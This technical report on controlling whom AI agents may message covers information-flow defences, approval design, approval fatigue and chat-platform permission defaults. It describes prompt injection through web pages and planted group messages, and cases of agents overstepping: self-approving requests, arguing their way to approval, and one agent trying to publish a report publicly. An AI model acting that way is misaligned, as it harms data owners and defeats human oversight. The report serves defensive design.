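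*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places CaMeL in a line of research on information flow that goes back to the 1970s. This approach is difficult because useful work often depends on outside text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in completed tasks on AgentDojo at up to 30% for CaMeL and a related design, FIDES.

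In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with five models. They compared CaMeL with their own system, PACT, which checks the origin of each argument separately. PACT lets a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient.

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
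| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

With CaMeL, agents completed between 36% and 51% fewer tasks than with no defence. CaMeL scored 100% on security with every model, but the test contained only 27 attack tasks, and the scores without a defence correspond to stopping 24 to 26 of them. The results therefore say more about the cost of CaMeL than about how much safety it adds. (The paper's text and its results table disagree about whether PACT scored 96.3% or 100% with two of the models, which amounts to one attack.)

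The comparison may also be unfair to CaMeL. Fan and colleagues say CaMeL makes one decision about a whole tool call and so can't treat the body and the recipient differently. But Girrens and Wang say a CaMeL policy can require a particular argument to come from a trusted source. If they are right, better policies might recover some of the lost tasks.

PACT's own weakness is that it must work out what each argument does and where its value came from. On 20 real tools, it correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time.

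Deciding which sources of addresses to trust is also hard. Some systems treat an address as a known contact if it has already appeared as a sender or recipient, so a stranger could qualify just by sending an email. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends trusting an address only if it came from a lookup the agent made, not from text that merely looks like a directory entry. This doesn't help if an attacker controls the directory.

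For replies, Nylas's guide suggests a simpler rule of copying the recipient from the original message's sender and reply-to fields, so that the model has no choice. But a sender can put any address in the reply-to field, so an outsider could still direct the reply to someone else unless the company checked that address against a confirmed one.

Scheduled tasks also complicate enforcement, because an agent may save an address one week and use it the next. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each saved value with a record of its origin. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. However, turning on its information-flow checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the first test and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the second. Completion fell mainly because SPA blocked outside data from determining important actions, even when the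 task required it.

### Combining the checks with human approval

Such losses count every blocked action as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that a company would usually ask a person to approve the action, so they also counted how many approvals each design needed. They started from FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced. FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the agent's view until the agent chooses to read it, then restricts what the agent may do without approval.

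Their own version, Prudentia, also tells the agent the rules so that it can plan actions that comply with them. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the completed tasks), though it completed slightly fewer tasks. These runs contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every necessary request.

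One of the rules in Prudentia permits a message if every recipient may read the data in it. This is close to the rule from Bhatt and colleagues that a task should use only what its whole audience may read, and a program can combine it with the allowlist. If $D$ is the set of people who may read everything in the message, the condition becomes

$$R \subseteq A \cap D$$

Suppose the summary quotes customer prices and one of the 8 people in the team channel is a trainee who is not allowed to see them. The allowlist alone would let the post through, but the combined condition would stop it.

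Prudentia is more permissive than this. It also allows a message if the agent decided to send it without relying on untrusted text, because a user may have good reason to share something with a person who can't open the original. The stricter condition seems safer for an unattended task.

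## Approving a wider audience

The recipient check blocks any message to someone outside $A$, the set of people a task may reach, so a task can reach more people only if somebody approves a grant. The check accepts a grant even if somebody approved it carelessly. If the approver saw only a channel's name, or clicked without reading, the wrong people may receive messages until the grant expires.

### What the request should show

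Suppose the sales summary has gone to the 8-person team channel for a few weeks, and its creator now wants to send it to "sales-all", which includes those 8 people. A useful request would contain the following.

| Part of the request | What the approver sees | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New people | 232, in addition to the 8 who already get the summary | A list much larger than the creator thought |
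| External recipients | 12, each with a name and company | A customer on a list that sounds internal |
| Content | Weekly totals and customer prices, with last Friday's summary attached | Data that some recipients should not read |
| Duration | 13 Fridays, ending on a stated date | Access that outlasts the need for it |
| Narrower option | Only the 228 addresses inside the company | A wider request than the job requires |

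The last row follows *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that recommends telling approvers what extra access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive option exists. The request should list the twelve outsiders first, since few approvers will read all 240 names to find them.

An approver can read the exact text of a single message, but a recurring task's future messages don't exist yet, so the approver can only accept a type of content, such as weekly totals without customer prices. An example message helps, but keeping other content out depends mainly on limiting what the task can read.

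*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a tool call. Most managers would approve "Share the summary with the sales team," for example, without knowing that the recipients include 12 outsiders.

Requests that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. One person might let the task save its full figures in a team folder in March, and another might let a customer open that folder in May. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a system that shows the reviewer what the pending action and earlier ones would do together. When the researchers used the system's monitor to block actions, far fewer unsafe ones went through. The equivalent for an access grant is a list of everyone who could see the data after the change, by any route.

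### Tying the grant to what the approver saw

An approval should cover only what was on the approver's screen. For a single message, a program can enforce this in four steps:

1. It resolves the recipients, stores them with the message and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the stored version changes.
2. It shows the approver that stored version.
3. Just before sending, it resolves the recipients again and recomputes the digest. If the two digests differ, it refuses to send and makes a new request.
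4. It marks the approval as used, so that a retry can't send the message twice.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gate, which checks that the tool call, its protected fields and its effects are all authorised for the same action, then uses up the permission.

For a weekly summary, the program can record the task's instructions, data sources and approved audience instead of a digest of the text, which changes every time. If the creator later adds a file of staff commissions, the approval should lapse even though the recipients are the same, because the approver never agreed to that content. Adding a new outsider to the list should also require a new request.

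Approval checks are easy to get wrong. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a content management system's documentation, describes two faults in the code that handled approvals for an agent. When the code failed to record an approval, it only logged a warning, so the agent could still take a destructive action with no record of who had approved it. The digest that tied a decision to what the reviewer had seen worked in only one of the interfaces. The developers decided to make the approval record fail closed, so that an action can't go ahead without it.

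A company that has to prove an approval to outsiders may want stronger evidence than a record in its own database. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes that the approver sign the exact action, which would let another organisation check the approval without relying on the agent's operator. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than a standard, and most internal grants probably don't need this kind of signature.

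### Keeping the agent out of the decision

An agent may ask for a wider audience, but ordinary code should fill in the request from the resolver's results and the stored message, because the agent's description may be wrong. Mittal and colleagues note that users often have to rely on an agent's potentially inaccurate report of its work, and they recommend showing evidence that the system itself produces.

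An agent's account can also be persuasive. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent might win approval with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

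Some approval systems would unintentionally let an agent approve its own requests. If the approver answers by email and the agent can send from that mailbox, the agent can send the approval itself. It can also approve the request if the approval page accepts the creator's login and the agent's browser is already signed in. Approval should require something the agent can't use, such as a code from the approver's phone.

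The allowlist and the grants also need to be stored where the agent's account can't change them. This is safer than relying on auto mode's rule against an agent changing its own permission settings, because a model applies that rule and may miss a violation.

A handover between agents can also make unapproved actions look approved. Anthropic explains that the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the work at the handover. Under a recipient limit, the second agent should have no wider audience than the original task, and a message from another agent should never count as approval.

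### Who should approve

An approver has to judge whether the wider audience is allowed to see the data and whether it should get the messages. Often nobody is well placed to judge both.

| Approver | Can judge | May overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Whether the task works and why it needs more readers | Data they may read but not share, and their own mistakes |
| Channel owner | Who is in the channel and whether they want the posts | How sensitive the data are |
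| Administrator | Whether company rules allow outsiders | Whether this summary suits this customer |
| Recipients | Whether they want the messages | Whether they are entitled to them |

The owner of an internal channel is usually the best person to approve posts to it. The creator has already decided that the post is a good idea, so asking a second person adds a check, as the principle of separation of privilege suggests. In a one-person business, the creator has to approve the post, but the approval request is still useful because it shows which recipients are outside the business.

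Sending data to external recipients justifies a second approval from whoever is responsible for the data, such as the head of sales for customer prices. An administrator can decide whether agents may write to a customer's domain at all, but in a large company, an administrator who had to rule on every request would soon stop reading them.

Requiring the recipients' agreement prevents unwanted messages. It would have spared programmers the thank-you emails they got from AI Village, and it suits newsletters and alerts. But it can't settle whether the company should disclose something, since a customer may gladly agree to receive another customer's prices.

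### How far a grant reaches and when it ends

The narrowest grant covers one message. A wider one lets a task write repeatedly to one recipient or a named group, and the widest common form covers everyone at a domain, including anyone who joins later. For a recurring report, one task and one named group is a reasonable limit. The grant should belong to the task, not its creator, because otherwise every other task that person runs could write to the same group.

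Many interfaces let users approve either one action or everything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The researchers then tested Conleash, which limits "Always Allow" to a stated boundary. Participants chose this limited version for 46.3% of requests, compared with 13.3% for an ordinary "Always Allow" that covered the whole tool. Conleash also let 41.9% of tool calls through without a new prompt because they fell inside a boundary the user had already accepted. With 16 people and six tasks, the percentages are rough, but they suggest that people will accept a limited approval if the software offers one.

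Software should not create a grant just because someone has approved the same thing ten times. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

A grant should end on a fixed date, or earlier if the creator leaves the company or changes the task. The Ontario hospital's meeting invitation shows what can happen without an end date. Somebody must also be able to withdraw a grant early. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke earlier permissions, but few of the research systems did.

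Quarterly expiry is a workable starting point for internal reports, though no study has compared different periods. Staggering the expiry dates helps, since an approver with 20 grants to renew on the same day may accept them as a batch. A renewal request should also show what has changed, for example "3 employees added, no new outsiders", because an approver learns little from being asked only whether to continue.

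### When nobody answers

An unattended task may need approval when the approver is asleep or on holiday. It can hold the message, send it only to the creator, or drop it. Silence should never count as approval, because the audience could then widen just because the approver was away. Sending first and asking later is no better if the message can't be recalled. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that by then the person is only being notified.

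For most reports, sending the result only to the creator works well. The creator is already in the starting audience, so nobody new sees the report, and a line at the top can explain that the team has not received it.

Holding a message for approval works for a customer reply, which is still useful a day later. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also favours drafts and staged actions where possible. Held messages need a deadline, because someone facing a pile of old drafts may be tempted to approve them all at once.

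The program should drop a message that delay has made wrong, such as a reminder for a meeting that has ended, but it should still tell the creator. Auto mode similarly asks a person to take over after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the program ends the run.

None of the three options is good for an urgent alert about a system failure. Someone should approve the alert's audience in advance and name a second approver for changes.

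### What users say they want to confirm

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked people how much control they wanted over an agent's actions. They recruited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 respondents to a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study. Each student used OpenClaw for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and wrote about what seemed most confusing or risky.

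| Task | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out, and all 20 students wrote that the agent had sent it without asking. One said the agent should have checked first, even though the student had told it to send the email. The researchers had rated the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students didn't much want to approve it. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the reaction, and that people seem to care more about actions that others can see and nobody can undo.

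That explanation is plausible, but Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate it from other explanations. The assignment check only identified a file, so the students could verify the answer before acting on it. The email also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), which may have reduced trust by itself. Still, the result supports treating an outgoing message differently from a file search. It doesn't show that the students would have read a confirmation carefully, especially after seeing dozens of them.

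### Approval fatigue

Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission requests in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true figures are probably worse. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A request for new external recipients should therefore look different from a routine renewal.

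Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue could do to safety. A filter scored 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after $\ell$ reviews was

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% of them at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. When the filter sent all 125 actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions.

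As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed curve, and nobody has measured that curve in people reviewing agents' requests. The simulation does show why extra requests can do more harm than taking up reviewers' time, and how an attacker could exploit them by hiding one harmful request among dozens of harmless ones. A company whose agent takes requests from the public should limit how many approval requests one outsider can trigger.

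One experiment gives reason to doubt that fewer approval requests produce better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group was asked to approve every action, while a second saw only the actions that a model had flagged. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and sending or publishing information.

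The group with rules received fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 on average, compared with 18.0) but blocked fewer of the 7 unwanted actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower. Participants in this group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. They approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the first group. For a public post announcing that the user was travelling, the approval rates were 48.4% in the group with rules and 20.6% in the first group.

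Nobody knows why the group with rules approved more, though their rules may have made them feel protected. Yan added some of that group's participants later without random assignment, and the comparison of approval rates covers only people who had chosen "ask". A rule about "sending or publishing" is much vaguer than a grant that lists 8 people. Even so, an approver may not think harder about a request just because requests are rare.

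What people see, and when, may matter more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants on the live web. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they could correct it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve people's success at intervening as much. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment.

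A grant resembles a plan because someone chooses the audience before the task runs. The study did not test grants, but it supports preventing bad messages over relying on a person to stop them midway. The approver also has to recognise the risky part. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research in which interruptions helped only if they made people think rather than click out of habit. One untested way to make approvers think would be to have them type the number of external recipients before accepting.

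### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic has figures on fatigue from a product in daily use. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for approval before it changed files or ran most commands. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which fits the idea that people engage more with a whole proposal. (They may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.)

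Better evidence comes from a test that an outside research vendor ran for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

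The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but the project wasn't theirs and they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to justify a new default. The gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. Applying 13.6% directly to recipients would be a mistake, because a list of outsiders' names may be easier to judge than a shell command.

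Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for many Claude Code users that August. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, which makes the question of approving a wider audience more relevant to people who use agents for email and documents.

A model doesn't get tired, so it could seem like a good replacement for the person who approves a wider audience. Auto mode has already stopped at least one agent inside Anthropic from sharing a report too widely. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

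In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, however, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented, which is the question a grant is meant to settle. For instance, it took a request to tidy up some work as consent to a destructive step, or it treated approval of an earlier action as covering a new one.

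A recorded grant removes that guesswork, because the program looks up whether the 12 outsiders are on it. It is safest to let a model block messages that a grant permits but never add people to the grant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving actions by hand when the work affects other teams.

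### 1,040 requests or 80

Suppose a company has 20 tasks that each send one message a week. If someone approves every message, there are $20 \times 52 = 1{,}040$ requests a year, which take about 17 hours to review at one minute each. If each task instead has a grant that someone renews every quarter, there are $20 \times 4 = 80$ requests a year. The reviewer could then take 13 minutes over each one in the same total time, which is long enough to read the names of the external recipients and a few old messages.

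Under the second scheme, the approver doesn't see the content of later messages. If the approver reads one message with each request, 960 of the year's 1,040 messages go out without review. The program still checks each message's recipients, but it won't detect wrong totals or an indiscreet remark about a customer in the summary.

How much protection this loses depends on how good the reviews were. Suppose 10 of the 1,040 messages are bad. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch one or two. The doctors in the simulation of AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two thirds of the errors, so reviewers like them might catch about three.

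Reviewing a message is worth its cost if

$$p \times c \times L > k$$

where $p$ is the chance that the message is bad, $c$ is the chance that the reviewer catches it, $L$ is the loss it would cause and $k$ is the cost of the review. If one message in 1,000 is bad and a review costs $1 of someone's time, a reviewer who catches a third of bad messages is worth having when a bad one would cost more than about $3,000. At 13.6% the threshold is about $7,400, and at 5% it is $20,000. (All the inputs except the catch rates are invented.)

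A wrong total in the team channel will rarely do much harm, because a colleague can point it out and the creator can correct it, but showing one customer another's prices easily could. Approving each message is therefore still worthwhile for the kinds of message that suit a draft-only setting, provided there are few enough for someone to read properly. If 2 of the 20 tasks write to customers and need approval every week, while the other 18 have quarterly grants, the total is $2 \times 52 + 18 \times 4 = 176$ requests a year, or between three and four a week.

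## Defaults in Slack, Teams and other chat platforms

A company that wants to control a task's audience has to use its chat platform's settings, which mostly determine which channels a program may enter and what kinds of action it may take there. These settings rarely depend on who is in a channel, and they usually apply to a whole app instead of one task. The Slackbot and OpenClaw settings described here date from autumn 2026. Vendors change settings often, so an administrator should check any setting in the live product before relying on it.

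### What a new Slack app can reach

In Slack, an outside program runs as an app with its own identity, called a bot user. According to Slack's *Sending and scheduling messages*, a new app starts with few permissions. Its developer requests scopes, which are permissions for specific kinds of action, and whoever installs the app in a workspace sees them before accepting.

Slack's basic scope for sending messages is chat:write, which lets an app post as itself. With chat:write alone, the app can post only in channels it belongs to, so somebody usually has to invite it first. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* describes an additional scope that lets an app post in channels it hasn't joined, but only public ones. The app must also have chat:write.

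| Scope | What the app can do | Effect on the audience |
|---|---|---|
| chat:write | Post in channels it belongs to and send direct messages | Grows with every invitation |
| chat:write.public | Post in public channels it has not joined | Adds every public channel at once |
| channels:join | Join public channels by itself | Removes the need for an invitation |
| users:read.email | Find a person's Slack account from an email address | Makes it easier to message anyone in the workspace |
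| chat:write.customize | Change the name and picture on a post | Same readers, who may think a colleague wrote it |

Channel membership limits an app only if the app can't add itself to channels. Stack Overflow's *Slack Granular Bot Permissions, Scopes, and Optional Functionality* lists channels:join among the scopes the company's Slack app can use, which lets the app join public channels automatically. An administrator who refused chat:write.public but accepted channels:join would gain very little.

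Direct messages are a bigger gap. Solace's *Slack Connectors*, a guide to connecting agents to Slack, warns that agents can send direct messages to any user in the workspace. Solace's tool accepts a channel, a user or an email address as the destination. Even if the sales summary's app has been invited only to the 8-person team channel, it could send the figures to everyone else in the company by direct message.

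Solace's guide also shows how an app can get more access than its task needs. The quickest way to create the app is to paste a ready-made configuration, which requests 16 scopes because it also covers a separate product that receives messages. Only 4 of the 16 are on Solace's list of scopes for sending messages. The other 12 include channels:join and several that let the app read conversations. A creator who only wants to send a weekly report should remove those 12 before installing the app.

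Slack has no separate permission for scheduled messages. An app with chat:write can schedule a message on Monday for Friday, and the channel may have new members by then. It is safer for the task to wait until Friday, check the channel's members and then post immediately.

### One token for many tasks

An app proves its identity to Slack with a token, which works like a password. The token usually grants all of the app's permissions, whatever the task. In Solace's product, all agents that share a Slack connection post as the same bot user and can use every channel the bot has joined.

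Suppose 20 tasks share one Slack app and each needs to post in a different channel. Slack would let each task post in all 20 channels, so a mistake in any task could reach every one of them. It would accept 400 combinations of task and channel when the company wanted only 20.

Solace recommends inviting the bot to fewer channels, granting fewer scopes, or creating separate apps for agents with different needs. Separate apps would solve the problem in this example, but someone would have to approve and maintain 20 of them, and each could still send direct messages to anyone in the workspace. The alternative is a recipient check outside Slack that takes into account which task made the request. A few sensitive tasks should have both a separate app and the check, while routine internal tasks can probably share an app that uses the check.

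An incoming webhook is narrower than either. It is a web address that posts whatever a program sends it, and the person installing it chooses the channel. According to an answer to the Stack Overflow question *can a slack bot join automatically a channel*, each webhook posts to a single channel. The answerer considers this a drawback because a developer needs a new webhook for each channel, but the limit suits a weekly report with one destination. A program can't use the address to message anyone privately, but new members of the channel will see the posts, and anyone who obtains the address can post there.

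*Permission Scopes*, from Slack's owner Salesforce, explains that a bot token remains installed after a company deactivates the account of the person who installed it. Slack therefore won't end a grant when a task's creator leaves, so the company's offboarding procedure has to cover that person's apps.

### Who approves a Slack app

By default, Slack members can install apps without a workspace owner's approval, though an owner can turn approval on, according to Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace*. Slack's *Set organisation level policies for apps* describes the same default for large companies on the Enterprise plan, where members can install any app in the workspaces they belong to. An organisation owner can set a policy that requires approval in all of the organisation's workspaces. A workspace owner can decide only on apps that the organisation has not already approved or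 restricted.

Slack can also restrict members to Slack-reviewed apps from its Marketplace. According to Slack's *Manage app settings and permissions*, this restriction doesn't stop members from creating and installing internal apps. An agent that a company builds itself is usually an internal app, so this setting wouldn't stop the sales summary.

When approval is turned on, requests go to workspace owners and any app managers they appoint. Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace* lists what the reviewer sees: the app's name, the requester, the scopes and any comments. The reviewer can refuse scopes the developer has marked as optional and accept the rest. When a developer later changes the scopes, members may have to ask again. If the reviewer refuses the new scopes, members can keep using the existing version, so the reviewer doesn't have to approve broader access to keep a report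 running.

Reviewers can't see from a Slack app request whom the app will message. A request for a sales summary app would list chat:write whether its creator planned to message one person or a channel shared with a customer. After approval, a member can invite the app to another channel without a new request, because the scopes stay the same. Slack also lets owners approve requests automatically under preset conditions. A seemingly cautious rule that accepted every app requesting only chat:write would let each of those apps send direct messages to anyone in the workspace.

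These controls also don't determine who may trigger an agent, which depends on the agent's own software. In a bug report, *Automation with Slack trigger no longer replying to any users but automation*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that an automation in a Slack channel had begun to reply only to its creator, and called the product "unusable". It isn't clear whether this was a deliberate limit or a fault. A limit would have been a reasonable default for a new automation, but the agent should have told colleagues that they needed permission.

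### Automated messages and posting limits

By default, Slack's "Allow automated messages" setting lets every member create messages that Slack sends automatically in response to certain keywords or phrases. Owners and administrators can turn this off. Slack describes the setting only as a control over these keyword replies, so it is not a reliable way to stop an app with the chat:write scope from posting.

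A company can also restrict posting in a Slack channel to a list of up to 100 people, which makes the channel read-only for everyone else. This is useful for a channel shared with a customer, where a wrong post would do the most damage. But the restriction protects only that channel, and a task's allowlist has to keep one sender out of many channels.

By default, members can also undo the posting limit by changing the channel's posting permissions, according to Slack's *Manage who can set channel posting permissions*, though owners can reserve this ability for fewer people. An owner who uses the limit to keep agents out should restrict who can change it. The owner should also test whether it blocks the app by having the app attempt a harmless post, since Slack's instructions describe the limit in terms of people.

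### Slackbot

Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, starts with a narrower audience than an installed app because it answers the person who asked. Slack makes it available to all members by default, and it bases its answers only on information the person asking can already view. This protects colleagues' private channels from that person, who can still paste an answer into a channel where others should not see it.

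Slackbot can also edit canvases, which are documents inside Slack. When it tries to change a shared canvas, the user has to click "Confirm canvas update" before the new content appears. However, users can choose to skip this approval in future unless an owner or administrator has unticked "Allow users to skip repeated approvals for file actions".

The name of Slack's "Per-file approval bypass" setting suggests that each bypass covers one file. If a colleague later shares a canvas covered by the bypass with a customer, Slackbot's next edit could reach the customer without anyone confirming it.

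Removing the option increases approval fatigue, but it seems worthwhile in a workspace that shares canvases with outsiders. If canvases stay within one team, the repeated approvals would probably have little benefit.

Email is a more serious case. If members connect a Google or Outlook account, Slackbot can draft and send email for them. Administrators control both with a single box, "Allow Slackbot to draft and send email", so they can't use it to allow drafts only. A company that wants drafts without sending would need to limit the connected mail account's permissions, if the provider allows that. Otherwise, it would need to leave the box unticked and go without drafts too.

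Web search is off by default. Slack doesn't say whether the email and calendar boxes are checked by default, so an administrator should look at both. On the free, Pro and Business+ plans, Slackbot is available to everyone or no one, so a company can't use this setting to try it with one careful team first. Enterprise customers can choose particular people and groups.

### Microsoft Teams

In Microsoft Teams, a bot's reach depends mainly on where someone has installed it. The developer decides whether the bot can work in personal chats, group chats or teams, and a user or administrator then adds it to a specific chat or team. Each company's administrator can also restrict which apps people may add and who may add them.

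A Teams bot can message someone first only if the app is already installed for that person or in a team they belong to. This is stricter than Slack's rule for direct messages, but if somebody adds the sales summary bot to a team of 200 so that it can post in one channel, the bot may also be able to message all 200 members privately. An administrator can remove most of this protection by giving an app permission to install itself for users.

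Resource-specific consent lets a team owner give an app access to that team's data without giving it access to other teams. For example, a bot in a channel normally receives only the messages that mention it, but with this consent it can receive all of them. The consent resembles a grant because it applies to one named team, but it has no expiry date, so the access lasts until someone removes it. It also doesn't limit where the app may send the data it reads.

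Copilot agents, which companies build with Microsoft's tools, may or may not ask for confirmation before posting, depending on the type of action and how the builder configured the agent. An agent that runs on a schedule may have nobody to ask, so its builder should assume that it will post without confirmation, and test this in a team with no outsiders.

### Telegram

A Telegram bot can't start a conversation with a user. The user has to message the bot first or add it to a group. Telegram enforces this in software, whereas AI Village's staff used an instruction to try to give recipients the same control over first contact.

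The rule prevents unwanted first messages but not the disclosure of confidential information. Someone who has messaged the bot once can later receive a confidential report from it, and a post in a group reaches everyone in the group.

Anthropic uses the same first step when people connect Claude Code to Telegram or Discord. The user messages the bot, receives a pairing code and approves it in Claude Code, which then adds them to an allowlist of senders. Some of these connections also forward permission requests to the chat, and anyone who can reply through such a connection can approve or refuse the agent's actions. Adding a colleague to the allowlist so they can ask questions could therefore also let them approve actions.

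### OpenClaw

People connect OpenClaw to their own chat accounts, so it can start with a much larger possible audience than a new Slack app. On WhatsApp, for example, it has no separate bot user, so it can see and respond in any group that its user belongs to, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*. Its defaults are now fairly strict about who may start the agent, but looser about where the agent may send messages.

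Under the pairing policy, a stranger who sends the agent a direct message receives an eight-character code, and OpenClaw doesn't process the message until the operator approves it. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, codes expire after an hour and each connected account can have only three pending requests. Approval covers direct messages, not groups.

The first approval can grant much more access than the operator intended. If no owner exists yet, approving a code from the command line also makes the sender the owner, who can change the configuration and approve commands. In the graphical interface, making the sender the owner is a separate checkbox. Operators who use the command line can avoid granting ownership by accident by setting up their own account as owner before approving anybody else.

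According to a copy of OpenClaw's *Groups* (2026) from 10 January 2026, the default let anyone in a group start the agent by mentioning it. By 12 January, OpenClaw had switched the default to an allowlist, which the current version still uses. Someone on the list also has to mention the agent before it replies. If the list is empty, OpenClaw blocks all group messages, so the default fails closed.

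The reply then goes to the whole group, since the allowlist controls who may ask, not who can read the answer.

By default, OpenClaw also shows the agent quoted messages and earlier conversation from people who are not on the allowlist. OpenClaw warns that this text can influence a request made by the owner. An outsider could therefore plant an instruction and wait for an authorised person to mention the agent. Changing the contextVisibility setting from "all" to "allowlist" filters out this text, but not web pages, attachments or other material that the agent fetches.

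**Scheduled jobs.** OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* classes the scheduling tool as sensitive because jobs keep running after the chat that created them ends. Non-owners can't use the tool through chat, whatever the configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)*, the commands for creating, editing, removing or manually running a job require administrator permission.

From OpenClaw's control page, administrators can also ask the agent to change or remove anyone's jobs. Requests sent through Slack or Telegram don't carry this authority, even if the sender's ID matches the administrator's. OpenClaw logs each use of the authority, according to its *Manage automations*. An administrator can therefore stop a bad job when its creator is away, without OpenClaw having to trust a sender's ID from a chat.

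In OpenClaw, a job that runs in its own session announces its result by default. If an operator creates the job in a conversation and sets no other destination, the result normally goes to that conversation. This is convenient but risky, because a job created in a group may report to the whole group every week. OpenClaw can also send results to a previously used destination, such as the last group conversation.

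The safer option is --delivery-target owner, which sends the result to an identified owner's direct messages. The owner may not be the person who wanted the report, so a company with several creators would still need to choose each recipient explicitly. OpenClaw shows the destination when someone creates or inspects a job, and the creator should check it before the first run.

Another option, --no-deliver, turns off only the automatic announcement. The agent keeps its message tool whenever a chat route is available, so it can still send messages. To prevent that, the operator also has to remove the message tool.

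Failure alerts also need a careful default. By default, OpenClaw sends an alert after two failed runs in a row, and the alert goes to the job's usual destination unless someone sets a separate one. If that destination is a channel with a customer in it, the customer would learn that the job had failed and might see details of the error. Sending alerts to the job's creator avoids this and reaches the person most likely to fix the problem.

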